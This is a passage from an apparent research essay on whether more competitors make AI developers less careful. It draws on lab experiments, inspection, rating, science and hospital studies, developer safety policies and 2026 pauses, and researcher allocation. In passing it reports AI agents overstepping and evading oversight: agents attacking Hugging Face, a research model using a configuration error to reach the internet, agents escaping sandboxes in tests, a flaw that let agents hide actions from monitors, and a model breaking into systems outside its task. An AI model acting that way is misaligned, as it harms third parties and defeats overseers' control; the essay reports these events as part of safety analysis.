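In the usual experiment, adding firms also makes cheating more attractive. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, separated this effect from the effect of the number of firms itself. In their standard version, a two-firm market earns the most if each firm produces 20 units, but each firm does best to produce about 27 if the other does too. With four firms, the figures are 10 and 16. With two firms, the extra profit from cooperating is 89 per cent of the extra profit from cheating, compared with 64 per cent with four.

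Hanaki and Masiliūnas then changed the rules so that a firm's profit depended on the average output of its rivals instead of the total. This kept the ratio at 64 per cent for two, three and four firms. The number of firms had no effect on average output or profit, though choices varied more in smaller markets. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that competition authorities should look at the incentive to collude more than at the number of firms. They also describe an older public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker, in which people contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four. That difference disappeared when each person's return from a contribution was the same in both groups.

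The number of AI developers can still matter despite this result. Under the altered rules, a firm that expands harms each rival less in a larger market because it is a smaller part of the average. The harm from a catastrophe caused by one developer would not shrink as the number of developers grew. In most of the race models, adding a developer also changes the incentives, for example by reducing each developer's chance of winning the prize. The experiment does suggest that a rule that changed those incentives could achieve much of what having fewer competitors would.

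Larger groups may also find restraint riskier, even when it would benefit everyone, because each player is uncertain what the others will do. Martinez Martinez and Normann designed experiments to isolate this effect. Suppose restraint works only if everyone shows it, and each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. A player who holds back then has an 80 per cent chance of success with one rival but only 41 per cent with four, so restraint is less attractive in the larger group even if the reward for success is the same.

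### From small stakes to a shared catastrophe

Evidence on the number of firms seems fairly reliable within the laboratory. *Tacit Collusion*, a review of these experiments, found little sign of publication bias but cautions that the experiments are only analogous to real markets. Professional experience may also matter. Hanaki and Masiliūnas mention a study in which two-firm markets colluded more than three-firm markets, but the difference was not significant when the participants were managers.

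The AI race experiment is less like the situation it studies. A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds, and the company in the story was anonymous, had no staff or investors, and could not speak to its rival. Experiments with small stakes are better for showing which way people react than for predicting how much risk a board would accept. The finding that people copy a rival's recklessness is more credible, because people also copy each other's last move in many other repeated games.

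The private setback is a bigger problem because it gives players a reason to hold back that a shared catastrophe could remove. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival chooses unsafe in every round. A player who always chooses safe earns 5.4 units for certain, and one who always chooses unsafe earns 6.8 on average, so there is little to gain from racing. A player who chooses safe once and unsafe afterwards earns 16.6 with no risk, because they finish half a step behind and only the winner can suffer a setback.

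If any setback wiped out both players instead, a player who always chose safe would keep an average of only 0.5 units, and one who stayed half a step behind would keep only 1.7. Matching the rival, which leads to a tie, would be worth 6.8 if both players faced a single shared 90 per cent risk, making it the best of the three choices. If each player brought a separate 90 per cent risk, the chance of escaping both would be 1 per cent, and matching would be worth about 0.7, less than staying behind. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly people would race against a rival they expected to be reckless, but only if a second reckless developer adds little to the danger. It could also understate people's willingness to agree on restraint beforehand, since each would have more to fear from the other's risks.

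Copying could also work differently in a larger group, which is more likely to include someone reckless. If people copy the most reckless rival, unsafe play would spread much faster among five developers than between two. If they copy what most rivals do, the extra developers might make little difference, or even reduce unsafe play. Experimenters could test which is true by running races with three or more people in which one setback ruins everyone.

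## Evidence from other industries on competition and safety

Firms in real markets have far more at stake than the few pounds in a laboratory race. Economists have measured whether firms in several industries became more or less careful when rivals arrived or came closer. The effect seems to depend on whom a firm has to please and whether those people suffer when its work is bad.

### Vehicle inspections

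Many governments let private stations test cars' exhaust emissions and let drivers choose the station. Most drivers want to pass even if their car pollutes too much, and the pollution from wrongly passed cars harms other people.

Chile's vehicle inspection industry is a useful case because the government decides how many firms serve each local market. About half of the more than 50 markets have only one. Between 2013 and 2024 the transport ministry brought extra firms into 13 markets, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) followed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, before and after a rival opened. At the existing firms, the overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for exhaust tests rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations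 turned away about half as many polluting cars.

Pass rates rose most when a monopoly station gained its first rival, and later entrants added little. The rise began at least two quarters before the new station opened. Firms knew about a year ahead that a rival was coming, and they may have wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

Two stations in a market share a fixed number of cars, and one that cheats can lose its concession, so both would do better if both were honest than if both cheated. In the model of Barahona and colleagues, the two firms end up either both honest or both lenient, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Chilean firms ended up lenient, which was the worse outcome for them. Leniency was still less dangerous to them than it would be to AI developers, because passing a polluting car does not destroy the station.

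The effect on air quality is less certain. Barahona and colleagues estimate that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 per cent in markets that gained a firm, which seems high given that cars are only one source. They also cite a Californian study in which repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on pollution. Accidents did not detectably increase, although stations also became more lenient about mechanical faults. One explanation is that drivers who learn that their brakes are worn have their own reasons to fix them or drive carefully.

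The effect in New York was much smaller. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by about 0.1 percentage points from an average of 93 per cent, which means stations passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The state fixes the price of a test, but a station that fails a car is 11 per cent less likely to see its owner the next year and may also lose the repair work. Stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones.

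Barahona and colleagues think the American effects are small because most stations there already have many rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they too found almost no effect.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research which found that carmakers with closer rivals cheated more on emissions. The researchers relied on measurements from the road because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran.

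### Credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

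Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained bond prices less well. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment-grade (safer) where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

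Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had merely grown in industries where default was becoming harder to predict. They predicted defaults from companies' accounts, and this worked as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. Their explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects future profits, and a new rival reduces those profits. Dividing a fixed stake among more AI developers reduces shared safety research for a similar reason. But competition could also make a reputation more valuable, since customers can leave a dishonest firm only if it has rivals.

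However, Becker and Milbourn also cite two cases in which competition had positive effects. When S&P began rating insurers, which had previously had only one rater, the ratings became more informative. The other case is analysts who recommend shares. Investors who use the recommendations pay the analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts can soon be checked, whereas a rating agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

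The effect of competition can also depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' incentive to win business with generous ratings.

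### Races between scientists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied these races using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with scores for how well each published structure fits the experimental data. They used characteristics such as the number of earlier papers about a protein to estimate how important it looked before work on it began.

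The most important tenth of proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to attract a race than the least important tenth. Teams finished their work on them over two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might also be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work out. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. The drop in quality for important proteins was smaller in those groups, which is consistent with racing being part of the cause. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers in several fields. Researchers who believed they had close competitors planned to work faster and run fewer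 quality checks. The experiment is probably the best evidence in any of these industries that rivalry itself causes haste, although it recorded only what people said they would do.

In Hill and Stein (2023), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. Scientists hurried even though second place was worth a good deal, which suggests that AI developers might also hurry in a market with room for several of them.

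Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, but a poor protein structure does not stop others from making a better one.

### English hospitals

England's National Health Service introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. In the 1990s, local health authorities bought care and bargained over prices, with little information about quality. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) measured quality by deaths after heart attacks and based their measures of competition on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. To estimate the effect of competition, they used the government's shift from promoting it until 1995 to discouraging it after 1997.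 They found that competition lowered quality but shortened waiting times, which buyers could see.

In 2006 the government required doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. It also fixed the price of almost every treatment and gave patients information on waiting times and, from 2007, death rates. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compares about 160 hospitals before and after the change. It measures concentration by adding up the squares of hospitals' shares of patients, so five equal hospitals score 0.2 and two score 0.5.

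After the reform, a 10 per cent higher concentration index was associated with a 2.46 per cent higher death rate among heart-attack patients, or about 13.5 per cent compared with the average of 13.2 per cent. The association with deaths from all causes was similar but weaker. Hospitals facing more competition did not spend more. Before the reform, hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates.

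A commentary published by the Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that such studies exaggerate the benefit of hospital competition. The studies assume that hospital records identify heart attacks reliably and that the statistics fully adjust for how ill patients were. Heart-attack patients also seldom choose their hospital, so competition could help them only by improving hospitals generally. American studies of heart-attack patients under fixed prices mostly found fewer deaths where competition was greater, but one in the Los Angeles area found more deaths.

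For planned hip and knee replacements, however, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021) found in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* that hospitals with more rivals lowered quality and made patients wait longer under the same reform. This was probably because hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price, so they had little reason to attract more patients.

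### Who suffers and who chooses

The results are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the people harmed by a firm's poor work are also the people it has to please.

| Case | Who suffers from poor work | Whom the firm has to please | Effect of more or closer rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust tests | Everyone who breathes the air | Drivers | More leniency |
| Bond ratings | Investors | Companies selling bonds | Less accurate ratings |
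| Protein structures | Later researchers | Journals and employers | Lower quality |
| Hospitals, 1990s | Patients | Health authorities | Lower quality, shorter waits |
| Hospitals after 2006, heart attacks | Patients | Patients and their doctors | Fewer deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006, hips and knees | Patients | Patients and their doctors | Lower quality |
| Share analysts | Investors | Investors | Positive effects |

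Hip and knee surgery is the only exception to the pattern, probably because the price removed the reward for good work. In AI, competition may reduce errors that hurt the buyer, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, as expected in models where customers reward safety. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never chose the developer, so in that respect frontier AI resembles the exhaust test. AI developers do have more reason for caution than inspectors, who lose almost nothing by passing a dirty car, because a catastrophe would also harm the developers' own staff and investors. In the race models, though, developers hurry despite this.

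Buyers also have to be able to see differences in safety. They can compare the price and benchmark scores of a new AI model within days, but not how carefully its developer tested it. Health authorities buying hospital care in the 1990s had a similar problem, and hospitals improved what those buyers could see. AI developers under pressure might likewise cut the testing that customers never see, and customers can't see the risk of an accident during training until one happens. Publishing reliable safety results could change this, but the English reform changed information, prices and choice together, so we can't tell from it how much the information helped.

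When prices are fixed, competition can make quality better or worse. Governments set the price of heart-attack treatment in England and of car inspections in New York, but competition improved the treatment and made the inspections laxer. Firms that can't compete on price compete on whatever else their customers value, which may be a careful doctor or a lenient inspector. AI developers set their own prices, and Gaynor and colleagues point out that economic theory makes no general prediction about how competition affects quality in that case.

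Regulators can limit the damage by setting a minimum standard, but they need a way to catch those who fall below it. New York withdrew 66 vehicle inspection licences in 2010 and suspended 109, yet stations still passed cars they should have failed. Barahona and colleagues argue that enforcement weakens when every firm cheats in the same way, because no station's pass rate stands out. Frontier AI has a weaker minimum standard than either industry, because neither California's act nor the White House Accord sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

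### Developers or their auditors

Inspection stations and rating agencies judge other people's products, so they are more like AI companies' auditors than like the companies themselves. Under the Accord, each developer hires its own auditor, much as a bond issuer pays its own rating agency. If auditors compete for this work, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one, and lenient audits might not be exposed for years, or until a disaster. Audits could weaken in this way even if the number of developers stayed the same.

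Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to one operator, or assigning drivers to stations if a single operator is politically impossible. An AI regulator could similarly assign auditors to developers. The single-operator recommendation does not easily apply to AI development, because a Chilean monopoly charges a price set by public tender and can lose its concession, while a lone AI developer would face no such checks unless a government created them.

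The studies also differ on which added rival matters most. In Chile it was the second firm, and if AI followed that pattern, going from five developers to three would change little. In credit ratings it was the third, and in New York leniency kept rising, in smaller steps, up to the sixth nearby competitor. None of these firms could build a lead that sped up its own next product, as an AI developer might, so an extra rival at the AI frontier could have a larger effect than in any of these markets.

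## How developers behaved when rivals were close behind

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have written into their safety policies how they would respond to careless competitors. In 2026, both had to decide whether to stop work on their strongest models while rivals were only weeks or months behind. These are the main cases between April 2025 and December 2026.

| Date | Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
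|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | A careless rival limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
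| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Postponed training its next model by at least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards |

Both times a company loosened its policy, it cited competitors and changed a written rule. The pauses and the delay affected actual work, and OpenAI's followed security failures.

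### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI rates its models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

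OpenAI's updated framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another frontier developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

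The reasoning behind the clause is strongest for misuse, because a filter on OpenAI's model prevents little if a rival's unprotected model already helps people build weapons. It is weaker for loss of control, because OpenAI's system could escape regardless of what the rival did. But the clause covers all three areas, including self-improvement.

The clause could apply more often when there are more developers, even if each one is as careful as before. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent with one rival and about 23 per cent with five.

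OpenAI also considers rivals in ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning on major releases, but it may redact parts, so outsiders may not learn how much this risk influenced a decision. OpenAI did not cite this factor when it explained Astra's safeguards in August and September 2026.

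### Shorter tests

The Decoder noted that the 2025 update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its framework that new training methods let it release better models more often, so it needs faster testing and relies more on automated tests, which it checks with occasional deeper investigations.

Shorter reviews do not necessarily mean less safety work in total. A company that tests one model for eight weeks spends as much time testing as one that tests eight models for a week each. But testers will miss a flaw that takes three weeks to find if each review lasts only one week. Competition probably encourages frequent releases, though a company without rivals would also want to sell its improvements quickly. The reports of shorter reviews are therefore weak evidence that rivals caused the change.

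### Anthropic's dropped pledge

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the loosening of the policy to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it was acting in anticipation of what rivals might do.

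Anthropic gave similar reasons elsewhere. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Competition may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic had found its lists of required controls too rigid, and it admits that it cannot yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold. It would probably have rewritten those parts of the policy even without competitors. A company may also find it easier to blame rivals than to say that a pause would cost it revenue.

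Three commitments in Version 3.0 depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
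| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the dangerous case in race models. Having more competitors also makes both promises to delay less likely to apply. Suppose each competitor independently has a 70 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all of them can is 49 per cent with two competitors and 17 per cent with five.

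Anthropic kept some protections that apply whatever its rivals do, including safeguards against people using its models to make known biological or chemical weapons. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose the danger anyway, the report must discuss those competitors. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve it. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

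According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some no longer trust any laboratory's promises. Such distrust could make later agreements harder to reach. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, and version 3.4 still included the commitments about competitors.

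### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

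OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

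OpenAI was partly following its own 2025 framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI rates its own models, and a company that cared only about speed could have delayed the rating. It took the more cautious view of Astra when a rival could have overtaken it within weeks.

Later in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI develops. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments,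 and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and that its new safety requirements slow releases.

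These cases show that a leading developer can stop for weeks with rivals close behind, but not that competition has no effect. OpenAI's models were also becoming better at hacking, which would have called for more safety work with any number of rivals. If competition had cut a month-long pause to two weeks, outsiders would have seen only the two-week pause. Condon also notes that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, so OpenAI may have been responding to them as well as to the danger.

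### What the pauses cost

Rivals kept releasing models, but Astra still ranked first on Epoch AI's index when it came out in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it less than six weeks after OpenAI restarted training.

It is unclear whether the pauses caused the change of leader. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the index rises by only about one point in that time, whereas Fable 5.2 beat Astra by five. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered more, since releasing it might have kept OpenAI in first place. It is also hard to tell from the release dates whether rivals sped up or slowed down in response, because developers start training models months before releasing them.

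Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's August pause, so customers probably noticed little at first. A developer that pauses training loses customers only later, if its next model is late or worse than a rival's. But customers who wanted Astra's most advanced hacking skills for defensive work were affected immediately, because OpenAI at first limited access to a group of testers.

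Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. That is a small sum for a developer of OpenAI's size, so the delay to research probably cost more. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. They were arguing for shared standards, so they had reason to emphasize the disadvantage of acting alone.

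### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its delay on the same day. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

The company used the time partly to protect its models from theft. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it then began to move more than 100 others.

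A six-week delay is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, and Chinese models as six to twelve months behind American ones. If Chinese developers do not slow down too, a six-week delay would shorten their lag by an eighth to a quarter.

In November, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its own policy required, although rivals were close behind. It had weakened that policy in February, when rivals were also close. Under the February wording, it had to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a highly capable model, or if every competitor already had strong safety measures. The first condition was hard to meet because GPT-6.2 Astra had arrived eight days after Fable 5.2.

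Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought a single company could not slow down without regulation. The pauses and the delay suggest that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, though nobody has yet tried it for a year.

Fear of rivals limited how far Anthropic restrained itself. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The law that Amodei proposed at the same time would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance. Anthropic's own wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept under a common rule. One possible reason is that, in Gan's model, restraint by one company out of three achieves only about 27 per cent of what a common limit would.

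Anthropic postponed the start of a training run and wanted other companies to postpone training too. OpenAI's statement of 30 November proposed shared safety thresholds but did not include a delay of its own. Any effect of the postponement on Anthropic's position will appear only when the model is due for release in 2027.

### Same rivals, different effort

Independent ratings suggest that companies competing with one another differ in how careful they are, so the number of competitors alone probably doesn't determine how careful a developer is. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Competition might explain why all the scores were low, but not why the best was more than four times the worst. A company could have reached 52 per cent by adopting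 practices that at least one of the others already used.

The ratings cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, and not all twelve companies were close to the frontier. They also date from 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Still, differences this large suggest that a company's leaders, resources and legal duties matter, as well as the number of its rivals.

Developers all face roughly the same number of competitors at the same time, so comparing them shows how differently companies behave under similar pressure, but not how any of them would behave with fewer rivals.

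Figures on safety spending are harder to compare. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. If those models used 30 of every 100 OpenAI chips, monitoring would use another 6. The estimate leaves out alignment research and security. Anthropic reports how many employees it moved to safety work, but 100 people could double a small team or add a tenth to a large one. The figures show that both companies increased their safety effort in 2026, but not which does more.

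The companies also produced these figures themselves, and higher spending does not guarantee better protection. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

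A company's safety results can also change quickly while its competitors stay the same. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into systems outside its task 56 per cent of the time, while its newer model, Astra, never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI faced much the same rivals with both models, so the better training that followed the attack is a more likely explanation than a change in competition.

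Developers have trouble judging how careful their rivals are. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes that perplexity will become a common metric of capability. Rivals could use these results to see how quickly OpenAI is progressing, but they would need other evidence, such as reports from outside evaluators, to judge how careful it is.

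## Whether alignment researchers should gather at one developer or spread out

The number of safety researchers at a developer depends on how many employers share the available people and on where those people choose to work. Some researchers think too many safety researchers have gathered at Anthropic. Others think one strong team would achieve more than several small ones.

### Where safety researchers work

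The leading developers do not publish how many safety researchers they employ. In early 2026 Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, estimated the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, just under a third.

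The estimate is rough. Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws, so the number doing alignment research is probably smaller. Glass.ai also missed staff whose public profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low, but none gave its own count. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work in late 2026 could have nearly doubled its figure.

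Researchers also move often. OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team in 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a public letter, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

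Others have left companies for governments and non-profit organisations. A reply to alignment researcher Mark Xu's note *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* gives three examples. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a non-profit and later joined the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute, and Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. People therefore move in several directions, but these examples don't show which is most common.

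### Dividing 100 researchers

In a note from about 2024, Xu thought Google DeepMind might build the most capable models because it had a lot of talent and owned its computers. Anthropic rented its computers, and might be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon kept them for its own models. Anthropic's models have since overtaken Google's, but the lead changes so often that it is still hard to know which developer will matter most.

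A simple calculation shows why this uncertainty favours spreading out. Suppose there are 100 researchers and two developers, and each developer is equally likely to build the system that matters. Let the benefit of a team of x researchers, measured as the chance that they make their developer's system safe, be

1 − exp(−x/50).

The first 50 researchers at a developer add 0.63 to the chance of success, and the next 50 add only 0.23. With 50 at each of the two developers, the chance is 0.63 whichever one turns out to matter. With all 100 at one developer, the chance is 0.86 if that developer turns out to matter and zero if it doesn't, an average of 0.43 when both are equally likely to matter.

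The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | 50 at each | All 100 at one |
|---|---|---|
| Developers equally likely to matter | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Odds of 70 to 30, all 100 at the favourite | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Both systems have to be safe | 0.40 | 0 |
| Research helps the other developer half as much | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Teams under 60 achieve nothing | 0 | 0.43 |

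At odds of 70 to 30, the best split is about 71 to 29, which gives 0.66. Sending everyone to one developer is best only if its chance of mattering is above 88 per cent. Believing that one developer is more likely to matter is therefore a reason to split researchers unevenly, but rarely a reason to send none to the other.

The fourth row covers research that other companies can use, so how researchers are split between developers matters much less. One reply to Xu made a similar point, that published alignment research is valuable whoever pays for it.

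When alignment researchers work inside developers, their chance of success falls as the number of developers grows. If five developers are equally likely to matter and each has 20 researchers, the chance is 0.33. If all 100 researchers work at outside organisations instead, and their work is half as useful to each developer as an employee's would be, the chance is 0.63 with any number of developers. The argument for working outside therefore gets stronger as the number of developers grows, though outsiders may find it hard to be even half as useful without access to unreleased models.

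Xu also thought the choice between a frontier developer and an outside organisation probably mattered more than the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He warned that if the public turned against AI companies after a disaster, people who had worked for one might find it harder to get other jobs.

### Influence inside a less careful company

Safety staff can also influence their employer, for example by objecting to a release or asking for more time to test. Xu conceded that research might be slower at Google DeepMind, where safety work involves more politics and bureaucracy, but he doubted that safety researchers made a difference mainly through their own research. He also suspected that personal preferences were skewing where researchers worked, since Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant workplace. He had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without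 considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff and outside critics has achieved a lot with modest effort. One reason is that companies fear losing people they need. That fear protects the public only at companies with safety-minded staff to lose. If everyone who disliked a company's conduct moved to a more careful one, the careless company would face fewer objections.

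Recent firings at OpenAI show how limited this influence can be. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that it fired them over safety concerns. Balesni thought they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

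Whoever is right, the dispute could discourage contact between researchers at different organisations. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and this kind of collaboration makes it more useful for researchers to be spread out. However, the dispute is weak evidence about safety teams inside developers, because outsiders hear about dismissals more often than about decisions that a safety team quietly changed.

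### The case for one strong team

Good researchers may make each other better by exchanging ideas and criticism. One reader who replied to Xu suggested that this could produce compounding returns, so that a researcher achieves more in a large, strong group than in a small one. The same reader guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher than Google DeepMind did, and thought a smaller company would be easier to influence.

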